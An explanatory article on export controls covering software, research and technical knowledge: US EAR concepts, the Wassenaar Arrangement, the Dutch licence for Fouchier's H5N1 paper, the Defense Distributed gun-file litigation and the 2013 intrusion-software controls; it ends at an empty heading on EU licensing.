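# Export controls on computing technology and the spread of controls on information since the 2010s

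## How export law treats software, research and knowledge

Export controls require a government licence to send certain items to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. Governments aim them at arms and at dual-use items, which are goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. For most of their history, export controls governed physical goods such as machine tools, radar sets and computers. Since the 2010s, governments have applied the same kind of rule to software for breaking into computers, computing power rented remotely, trained AI models and, in a few cases, scientific papers.

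American law is the most prominent in this history, partly because the United States claims authority over many goods made in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and some of the less sensitive military ones. The State Department licenses most arms under separate rules. The members of the European Union share one dual-use regulation, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs its own system. Many national lists are based on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees common control lists by consensus.

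### Goods, software and technology

An "item" in the American rules is a commodity, a piece of software or a piece of technology. According to BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, technology is the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, in any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking. A machine for making chips is a commodity, the program that runs it is software, and an engineer's explanation of how to build the machine is technology.

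BIS sorts controlled items into ten subject categories, each divided into five groups lettered A to E. Every entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For encryption, 5A002 covers equipment, 5D002 covers software and 5E002 covers technology. The 5 stands for telecommunications and information security. Anything under BIS's authority but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

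The first long fight over software controls was also about encryption. At the start of the 1990s the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition, and American companies could generally sell abroad only versions with keys short enough to break. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon turned up overseas, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. MIT Press, however, could sell PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could mail abroad and scan back into a working program. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still excludes printed books of encryption source code but covers the same code on a diskette unless it meets separate conditions for public availability. The Clinton administration moved civilian encryption to the Commerce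 Department's list at the end of 1996. It loosened the rules in January 2000, as companies complained of lost sales and some judges treated code as speech. Companies could then export most retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and programmers could post open source code online once they had notified the government.

### How a control attaches

Exporters usually use the Commerce Control List to determine whether an item needs a licence. They find the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and check its reasons for control against the destination country. The same chip may therefore need a licence for one country but not another.

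A control can also depend on how an item will be used. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* gives the example of chemical and biological weapons. An exporter who knows that an item will help to make them needs a licence to send it to any destination, and this applies to every item under BIS's authority, including EAR99 items. End-use controls have recently expanded to computing services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a November 2026 rule on advanced chips in data centres. The rule requires a licence when the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips stay where they are.

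Controls on a named recipient work mainly through the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS first published it in February 1997, when the concern was weapons proliferation. BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy, provided officials have "specific and articulable facts". This much broader test opened the list to ordinary technology companies. A listing can cover every item under the EAR, and it applies even when the listed organisation is only the buyer or an intermediary. In September 2025 BIS extended the listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change about six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

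The quickest way for BIS to impose a licence requirement is to send a company an "is-informed letter", which makes a particular export subject to a licence from then on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that the letter is confidential, so competitors, customers and the public may not know about it. BIS can use the same power to name a recipient to a single exporter without putting that recipient on the public list. For foreign-made goods, BIS can even give notice orally, provided a senior official confirms it in writing within two working days. The Commerce Department sent its best-known is-informed letter to the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, which raised the question of whether using a model remotely is an export at all.

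The foreign direct product rule extends these controls beyond goods with some American origin. An item made in a foreign factory falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence before its maker sells it to a customer in a third country. Each version of the rule is also limited to a specified destination, recipient or use. The number of versions has grown, and the text in force in August 2026 has eleven, including separate ones for Russia, Iran, supercomputers and advanced chips.

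BIS can also require American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting certain foreign weapons or military-intelligence work anywhere in the world, even if no American item changes hands. Apart from this and one other narrow prohibition, the EAR do not control services as such. This gap is important when customers rent computing power instead of buying machines.

### Exports without a shipment

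Under the EAR, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". An email to a colleague in Berlin counts as an export, as does a download or a telephone call. Such intangible transfers leave nothing for a customs officer to inspect, so compliance depends largely on the people who hold the information.

Export law controls the sharing of knowledge through what BIS calls a release, which happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in speech or writing. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Under the same revision, an unclassified file protected by strong end-to-end encryption can now be sent across borders, including to cloud storage, without counting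 as an export, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in a country under an American arms embargo. If a hacker steals controlled designs from a company's database, the hacker, and not normally the company, has made the release.

When someone in the United States passes controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this "deemed export" as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents, refugees and some other protected groups do not count as foreign persons under this rule. The rule covers human-readable source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, someone needs a licence only if they transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and would need a licence to send the same technology to that person's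 home country.

In one afternoon, a supervisor in an American engineering laboratory might show three things to a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa.

(a) *A published paper* on how to make a controlled sensor does not require a licence, because published information is outside the EAR, whatever its subject and whoever reads it.

(b) Showing her *unpublished source code for a controlled item*, which a company has lent to the laboratory in confidence, is a deemed export to China. It needs a licence if sending the code to Shanghai would need one and no exception applies. Code that the laboratory wrote itself during open research and intends to publish is exempt. The rule also has an odd gap in the field where American controls on China are tightest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* describes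 an October 2022 policy that lets companies release certain technology and source code for advanced computing and chip-making to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence.

(c) *A controlled machine in operation.* Usually no licence is necessary. The machine stays where it is, so the only issue is what she learns from it, and a brief look seldom teaches anyone how to build or maintain one. The EAR also define "use" narrowly, as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. RPI, an engineering university in New York State, tells its staff that a deemed export typically requires all six, and routine work with controlled equipment falls well short of that. Some list entries, however, name only one or two of the six, and for those a training session with the manual might be enough to count as a deemed export. A supervisor who opens the casing and explains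 how the manufacturer made the parts is sharing production technology, which the definition of "use" doesn't cover.

EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a listener's nationality does not make a seminar held in the EU an export. The law does cover electronic transmission out of the EU, and it can cover technical assistance to a visitor from abroad if the assistance is for a weapon or certain military uses.

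### Published information and fundamental research

Two sections of the EAR are mainly responsible for keeping science outside the system. Section 734.7 treats unclassified technology or software as "published" once the public can get it with no restriction on passing it further, for example through open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences or websites. It also allows a researcher to send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before publication, if the intention is to make it public on acceptance.

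The owner of unclassified software can remove it from the EAR by making it available to everyone. When BIS revised the section in 2016, one commenter called posting on the internet a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the posting brief. BIS nonetheless confirmed that published software is not subject to the rules. The Harvard Law Review essay connects the exemption with free-speech values. There is also a practical case for it, since a licence requirement does little to control a file that anyone can download. Special conditions still apply to encryption software, and since 2020 BIS has also kept control of published files that let a machine make a firearm.

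Under section 734.8, technology and software from fundamental research are outside the EAR, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it makes no difference whether a journal accepts the paper. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The 2015 draft of the section covered only technology, but thirty-two commenters objected that findings can be written in a programming language as well as in English, and BIS agreed to include software. It refused a request to exempt physical objects that come out of fundamental research, so a laboratory that builds a controlled prototype still needs a licence to ship it.

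The idea comes from NSDD-189, a presidential directive that the Reagan administration issued in September 1985 amid fears that efforts to keep technology from adversaries would stifle open science. The directive, formally titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), counts both basic and applied research as fundamental and distinguishes them from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", in the words of the White House announcement in the Reagan Library (1985). Where national security required control over federally funded research, the government was to use classification, the formal marking of information as secret.

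The directive's promise had an important qualification. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes it as allowing no restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export control rests on a statute, so the exception can apply to it. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, reported relief among academics but warned that a closer reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. In 2016, a commenter argued to BIS that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded. BIS replied that this was "incorrect", because the government may also control unclassified technology that does not meet the criteria of section 734.8. The protection a university can rely on day to day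 is therefore the one in the EAR, which BIS can rewrite by regulation.

A laboratory can also lose the exemption through its own contracts, usually by giving a sponsor the right to block publication. If a company pays for a project and may withhold the results, those results are no longer "intended to be published", and showing them to a foreign student can be a deemed export. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own confidential data or ask for a short delay to file a patent. Limits on who may take part also matter, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California warns its scientists that accepting a citizenship rule for the research team forfeits the exemption. Researchers also lose the exemption if they decide to keep a result proprietary. Results regain their exempt status once every restriction on publishing them has expired.

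A research project's exemption does not cover everything the researchers use. Controlled software that a company supplies, for example, stays controlled even if the researchers publish everything they discover. The EAR also exclude some other kinds of information, including the content of university catalogue courses and published patents.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Outside the United States the exemptions are narrower. The Wassenaar lists, which the European Union copies into its own regulation, exempt technology that is "in the public domain", is "basic scientific research", or is the minimum needed for a patent application. Only the public-domain exemption also covers software, which has a separate exemption for ordinary retail products. Information is "in the public domain" only if it has already been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, so an unpublished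 manuscript submitted to an editor does not qualify. Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective."

If a group in California finds a better way to etch a controlled type of chip and plans to publish it, the work is fundamental research under American rules, and the group needs no licence to discuss its results with foreign colleagues. A group in Eindhoven with the same result and the same plan may need a licence to send the draft outside the EU, because the work is applied, as most engineering is, and the paper is not yet public. On a strict reading, the European rules can even require a licence to publish.

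These notes come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is fairly loose and is not a treaty. Its members agree on the lists, but each writes them into national law and decides for itself which licences to grant. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of Western allies and Japan whose members could veto one another's sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc. COCOM disbanded on 31 March 1994, and Wassenaar began in 1996 with a wider membership that included Russia. It now has 42 member states, and China has never joined.

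Because changes require consensus, any member can block one. Experts discuss proposals through the year, a plenary meeting in December adopts those that no member opposes, and national officials then have to turn the result into law. That last step can take most of a year. BIS added the December 2017 changes to the American list in October 2018. The procedure suits machine tools, whose important specifications change slowly, but is poorly suited to technology that changes within months. Correcting a badly drafted entry is as hard as adding a new one, because corrections also require consensus.

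Russia's membership has made agreement even harder. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most other members imposed sweeping export bans on Russia, but it kept its seat and therefore its veto. Governments that want a common control on a new military technology now need Russia's consent, even though they mean to withhold that technology from Russia. Members deliberate in confidence, so outsiders can rarely establish who blocked a given proposal, but they can see more governments adding entries to their national lists on their own authority. For example, BIS records that Japan added advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, to its list on 23 July 2023, and that the Netherlands added the same equipment on 9 September 2024.

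## Papers and files that needed a licence to publish, 2011 to 2021

### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

Under the strict reading of the European rules, even a journal article can need an export licence. The Netherlands applied that reading in 2012 to an article by Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam who studied H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 had by then killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, Fouchier announced that his group had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

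The first attempt to hold the details back came from the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research others could misuse. The board reviewed Fouchier's manuscript and a similar one from a group in Wisconsin. In December 2011 it asked the authors and the two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. The request had no legal force. Under American export law, details held back from publication could also have lost their exemption, and sending them privately to a flu laboratory abroad could then have needed a licence. In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and recommended publishing both in full, though it split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's.

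The American debate surprised the Dutch government, and its officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had. The EU's dual-use list covered dangerous flu viruses and the technology for producing them. *Science* is based in Washington, so in the government's view Fouchier would be exporting technology by sending his manuscript to the editors.

Fouchier replied that the work was basic scientific research, which the EU rules exempt. He also said it would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, which probably weakened his case because the exemption excludes work aimed primarily at a practical objective. A Dutch official said that close study of the legislation had "convinced us that the basic scientific research exemption is not applicable", according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre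 at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier answered, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript."

Ron Fouchier applied for the licence under protest and received it on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published his H5N1 paper that June. If he had published without a licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

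Erasmus then went to court over the principle. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that Erasmus claimed two exemptions. The first was for basic research, since Fouchier wanted to understand how the virus comes to spread between mammals. The second was for information in the public domain, since his methods were already well known. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, holding that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. The judges also relied on European rules against the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), and Fouchier said he was "stunned".

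The court's reasoning is open to doubt. Most laboratory experiments have a practical goal, in that the researcher is trying to make something happen. But the EU definition depends on the work's *primary* purpose, and a biologist may alter a virus mainly to learn which changes matter. If an experiment's immediate aim were enough to rule out the exemption, little experimental biology on listed pathogens would qualify.

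No higher court examined that reasoning. On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling because Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it, which left nothing to decide. According to Arms Control Law, the appeal court held that the lower court should never have taken the case. The annulment removed the judgment against Erasmus without ruling in its favour, so Dutch officials could still demand a licence for the next paper. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, found the scope of the research exemption contentious in the United States as well as in Europe. The American government had by then turned from the papers to the experiments, with the White House suspending new grants in October 2014 for certain research of this kind on flu and two other viruses.

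### Gun files on the internet

Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, started posting designs for gun parts in December 2012. In 2013 it added a design for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded the design more than 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May 2013 the State Department wrote to the group that it might have exported controlled technical data without permission, and told it to take the files down while officials reviewed them.

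The department relied on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its licensing rules for weapons. These cover "technical data" about anything on the US Munitions List, which at the time included ordinary pistols and rifles. The rules treated disclosing such data to a foreign person, inside the country or abroad, as an export. The department argued that posting a file on a public website was also an export, because foreigners could open the site. It restricted the files that direct a computer-controlled mill to cut a rifle part, but not the desktop mill that Defense Distributed sold for that purpose or the mill's manual.

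ITAR also exempts information in the public domain, but the State Department read the exemption as covering only information that was already public, so anyone who wanted to publish new technical data needed approval first. If the files had been on the Commerce Department's list in 2013, posting them would ordinarily have released them from export controls.

Defense Distributed removed the files and asked for a formal decision on whether ITAR covered them. The regulations set a target of 45 days, but the State Department took nearly two years and then decided that ITAR covered most of them. In 2015 the group sued, arguing that the licence requirement violated its freedom of speech. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it publish while the case went on, but the Western District of Texas refused in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2015).

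In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal of an injunction by two votes to one. The majority compared the harm each side would suffer if the interim decision proved wrong. Defense Distributed might temporarily lose its constitutional rights without an injunction, but an injunction would let it release new designs, and even if it later lost, "the files posted in the interim would remain online essentially forever". The majority took no position on whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the licence requirement was constitutional. When the full court declined to rehear the case, dissenting judges objected that the panel had accepted "a mere assertion of a national security interest". The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2018.

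The State Department then reversed its position and agreed, in a settlement announced in July 2018, to let Defense Distributed publish. The group put its files back online on 27 July. Several states sued to stop this, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the settlement nationwide. Defense Distributed took the files down and for some months mailed them to American customers on USB drives, because the dispute was about publishing them online.

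Meanwhile, the government was moving most non-automatic firearms from the State Department's list to Commerce's. The 2018 proposal would have applied Commerce's ordinary rule on published information to gun files, and many of the nearly 3,000 comments objected. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) conceded that printed guns had little military use but said that unrestricted files would undercut efforts against arms trafficking. The bureau therefore added a special clause to the rule on published information.

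The clause, paragraph (c) of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, keeps control of a file posted on the internet if three conditions hold:

- it is for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that American law treats as the gun itself);
- it is in an electronic format;
- it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled mill or similar equipment.

The clause does not cover a book about gunsmithing, and Americans may still hand or mail the same file to one another within the country. The transfer to Commerce was due to take effect on 9 March 2020, but Judge Lasnik blocked it for these files a few days earlier. In April 2021 an appeals court overturned his order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision, and the files moved to Commerce the following month.

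### Whether code is speech

The free-speech objection to such licences is that they are prior restraints, official orders that forbid a communication before it happens. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional and allow a licensing system for speech only if officials decide quickly, the speaker can promptly reach a judge, and the government goes to court to justify a ban. In a brief for the gun case, the digital-rights group EFF (2015) argued that ITAR lacked such safeguards. Judge Edith Jones, who dissented in the Fifth Circuit, agreed. She pointed to the two-year wait and to rules that shielded refusals from judicial review and let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought it "advisable". She also noted that the State Department had never before enforced these controls against files posted on the internet, and that Justice Department lawyers had warned around 1980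 that applying them to unclassified information would probably be unconstitutional.

This argument works only if a computer file counts as speech. The main support for that claim comes from two cases in the encryption dispute of the 1990s, which the Third Circuit reviews in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without first getting an export licence. A divided Ninth Circuit panel sided with him, reasoning that people can read source code and that cryptographers use it to state ideas exactly and check one another's work. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute became moot before it could, so *Bernstein* isn't binding.

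*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands, but the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules violated the First Amendment. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code to show students how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, under which the government can win if a restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

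The government replies that some files act as devices. BIS described the files in its 2020 clause as "functional in nature" because they can cause a machine to turn raw material into a gun, and said that limits on them do not violate free expression. *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 copyright case, gives this argument some support. The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted the program's ability to make a computer unlock a disc.

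Jones answered that a design file does nothing by itself. Someone must supply other software, a printer, materials and the skill to assemble the parts, so in her view such a file differs "only in degree" from a blueprint. Her point is strong against the 2013 letter, which covered drawings and written instructions as well as the files, but weaker against the 2020 clause, which BIS limited to files a machine can use as they are.

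The Third Circuit gave the fullest recent answer on whether the First Amendment protects code in February 2026, in a case about a New Jersey law against distributing printable-gun files to unlicensed people in the state. It held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code". Judges must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how they use it and for what purpose. The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because a score has no purely functional use. It also observed that robbing a bank may teach others how to do it, but is not protected speech. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment covers gun files. Defense Distributed had not explained what its files did and had turned down a chance to amend its complaint, so the Third Circuit upheld a lower court's dismissal.

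Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to rule on whether code that communicates something is covered "without more". The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's opposing brief on 25 November 2026 and no decision yet. Even a ruling for the company might not affect export licences, since the New Jersey law is a criminal ban on distribution within one state. Courts have upheld convictions for taking controlled technical data to a particular foreign country, but no appeals court ruling now in force decides whether the government can require an export licence before someone publishes unclassified information to the world.

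### Before and after publication

The Dutch licence requirement was effective because the full paper had not yet appeared. Fouchier had described his results in Malta, but only the authors, the editors and a few reviewers had the details. Threatening one researcher with prosecution was enough to keep the details within that group until the government decided on the licence.

The State Department wrote to Defense Distributed only after the files had been downloaded. The group took them down at once, but copies were still on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside the department's control, when the Fifth Circuit ruled more than three years later. By then other people had posted designs for printable handguns that fired six or eight shots. The 2018 injunction also came too late, four days after the group had put its files back online.

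The Fifth Circuit majority kept the restriction on new files while the case continued, partly because a file can't be withheld once it has been published. But the same reasoning applies to almost anything a government wants to stop people publishing, since no publisher can take back what readers have copied. It also treats the publisher's loss as temporary, although Defense Distributed waited five years between the State Department's letter and the settlement.

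## The 2013 control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members wrote new control-list entries for hacking tools, whereas officials in the bird flu and gun-file cases had applied existing lists to new kinds of information. The members meant to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also covered much of the ordinary work of people who find and fix security flaws.

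### Spyware sales to repressive governments

From the early 2010s, security researchers repeatedly found that governments with poor human rights records had European spyware. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts several cases. FinFisher, from the British and German company Gamma International, could copy a phone's messages, contacts and photos and record its calls. In 2013 researchers found evidence of it in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, though Gamma denied that the products they identified were FinFisher. The United Arab Emirates used both FinFisher and a rival product from the Italian company Hacking Team against Ahmed Mansoor, an activist now serving a 15-year sentence. Ethiopia used Gamma's technology to spy on a US citizen in Maryland. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a research centre at the University of Toronto, rather than the American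 government, discovered this.

Export lists did not cover some of these products. France and Britain, both criticised for allowing such sales, each proposed a new entry, and the Wassenaar members adopted both. The British proposal covered "offensive cyber tools", or malware that takes control of a device, according to *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013), written for the campaign group Privacy International.

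The second entry covers systems that tap the internet backbone of a city or country, search the traffic for personal information and map who is in touch with whom. A product needs a licence under this entry only if it has every function listed. The entry has caused much less dispute than the one on intrusion software.

### What the wording covered

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

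Intrusion software itself was not on the list. The control fell on the things around it.

| Item | Example | Controlled in 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | The program running on a victim's phone | No |
| Systems, equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it | The console from which a police force sends the program and reads what it collects | Yes |
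| Technology for developing it | Unpublished notes on how to get past a phone's protections | Yes |

There was some sense in leaving the spyware program itself off the list. A spyware company's customers pay for the console, while the program ends up on the phones of people who never asked for it. If the program had been listed, someone who flew abroad with an infected phone might have been exporting a controlled item, and so might an antivirus company that sent a malware sample to a foreign colleague.

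The control caused problems for defenders because they use the same kinds of tools and knowledge as attackers. Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a phone made by a company in Seoul. She writes a program that uses the flaw to take over a test phone, because the company is more likely to act on a report it can reproduce. She emails the program to the company with an explanation of how it gets past the phone's protections. The program is intrusion software and needs no licence, but the explanation is information for developing intrusion software, so the technology entry could cover it. If she also sends a tool she built to generate variants of the program, the software entry could cover that.

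The public-knowledge exemption would not cover her report, because she is keeping it private so that criminals can't use the flaw before the company fixes it. She would need no licence to post the report online, though that would be more dangerous.

Just Security, a law and policy site, warned early on that the new language did not clearly achieve what its proponents intended. It doubted that governments could write rules that covered FinFisher without also covering self-updating programs and information about software flaws. It also questioned whether the distinction between intrusion software and the software needed to run it would work in practice.

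### The American proposal of May 2015

The EU adopted the new entries in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). On 20 May 2015 the United States published only a proposal, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions apart from exports for the American government. BIS promised favourable treatment for some recipients, including American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have judged other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. Applicants would have had to hand over the relevant parts of their source code on request.

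BIS also settled some doubts about the wording, mostly against the researchers. It read the technology entry as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which describes the Chicago researcher's private report fairly well. It said that the software entry covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to break into their own systems to find weak points. It also proposed a presumption of refusal for any item with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws that had no fix yet. A tool for demonstrating newly found flaws could easily meet that description.

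BIS received almost 300 comments. Its later rule in the Federal Register (2021) groups the objections into three categories: the entries were too broad and poorly described the items they were meant to cover, the licensing burden on legitimate business was heavy and unnecessary, and the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and other security companies pointed out that ordinary protective products also "hook" into a system and change its code. The industry thought proof-of-concept code and automated tools for finding flaws were also at risk.

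BIS dropped the proposal in the summer of 2015. Researchers at first expected a second draft, but the government instead went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text itself. A less strict American rule would have been quicker, but it would not have helped an American company whose researchers, customers or suppliers were in other member countries, where the 2013 wording would still have applied.

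### HP and the Tokyo hacking contest

HP's withdrawal from a hacking contest in Japan shows how the wording could disrupt research even when no licence was refused. Contestants at Mobile Pwn2Own win money by breaking into phones through previously unreported flaws. HP's Zero Day Initiative, which had sponsored the Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver in spring 2015, bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the affected company. For the Tokyo contest that November, this would have meant transferring controlled technology within hours from a researcher of one nationality to an American company and then to a manufacturer, perhaps in a third country.

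HP's lawyers could not find a way to get licences that fast. HP's Jewel Timpe told Threatpost, a security news site, that "there was no clear path to do that easily and quickly" and called the withdrawal a business and legal risk decision. The company reportedly spent more than a million dollars on legal fees looking into the question. Timpe would not confirm the figure, but the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said it was "not a joke". Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording and began looking for another sponsor.

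This is a single case, and Japan's version of the rules was part of the problem, since both Timpe and Ruiu found Canada's much clearer. No one knows how many individual researchers kept quiet about flaws for similar reasons, but HP had lawyers and money, which a student with a flaw to report usually lacks. The confusion was also widespread. Threatpost itself reported that exploits, the programs that make use of a flaw, needed export licences, which the Wassenaar text did not require.

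### The 2017 amendments

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed on three changes. They narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", to focus the entries on tools for malicious use. They excluded products that only provide basic software updates. Most important for researchers, they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

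Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The Chicago researcher's explanation is now exempt, even if neither she nor the company publishes it. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that the exemption covers a researcher who privately sends an exploit to a vendor outside the United States.

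Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that the old controls "could have had a negative impact on legitimate cybersecurity", a concession from a government that had agreed to them four years earlier. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) was less enthusiastic, describing a few minor changes of wording. The Register had been concerned about tools such as Metasploit, a popular kit for testing systems against known flaws.

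The new exemption did not settle that worry, because it covers technology but not software or equipment. "Command and control" also still fairly describes what many penetration-testing products do, as BIS acknowledges in its answers. Open-source tools are less affected in the United States, because published software is outside the EAR.

### The American rule and its licence exception

BIS finally put the entries on the American list in a rule of October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. It softened them with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), under which companies can send the controlled tools and technology to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover:

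- countries under the strictest American embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea;
- government users in a long list of countries that includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with limited allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan;
- private users in China, Russia and some other countries, unless they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or American subsidiaries, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response;
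- anyone at all, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the item will be used on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

The 2021 rule is much closer to the original purpose than the 2015 proposal was, because the licence requirement now depends mainly on who will use the tool and what for. The public response was correspondingly mild, with 12 comments.

Some researchers still objected. One commenter said that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2022), BIS agreed that they sometimes would, but refused to change the requirement. Others complained that researchers often share what they know when there is no particular flaw to fix. The disclosure exemption does not cover this sharing, although BIS says that much of it, such as descriptions of attackers' methods,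 was never controlled, and that open research may qualify as fundamental research.

BIS estimated that the rule's paperwork would cost $2,520 a year, based on 170 extra licence applications taking about half an hour each. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered BIS a better figure. The criticism was reasonable, because the estimate leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence.

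BIS closed one loophole in the final rule. Many penetration-testing products contain encryption and therefore come under the older encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. A company could have escaped the ban on exports for unauthorised hacking by adding encryption to its product, so BIS wrote the same ban into the encryption exception. The larger gap for services remains because, according to BIS's answers, running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even when the client is abroad.

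### Licensing in the European Union

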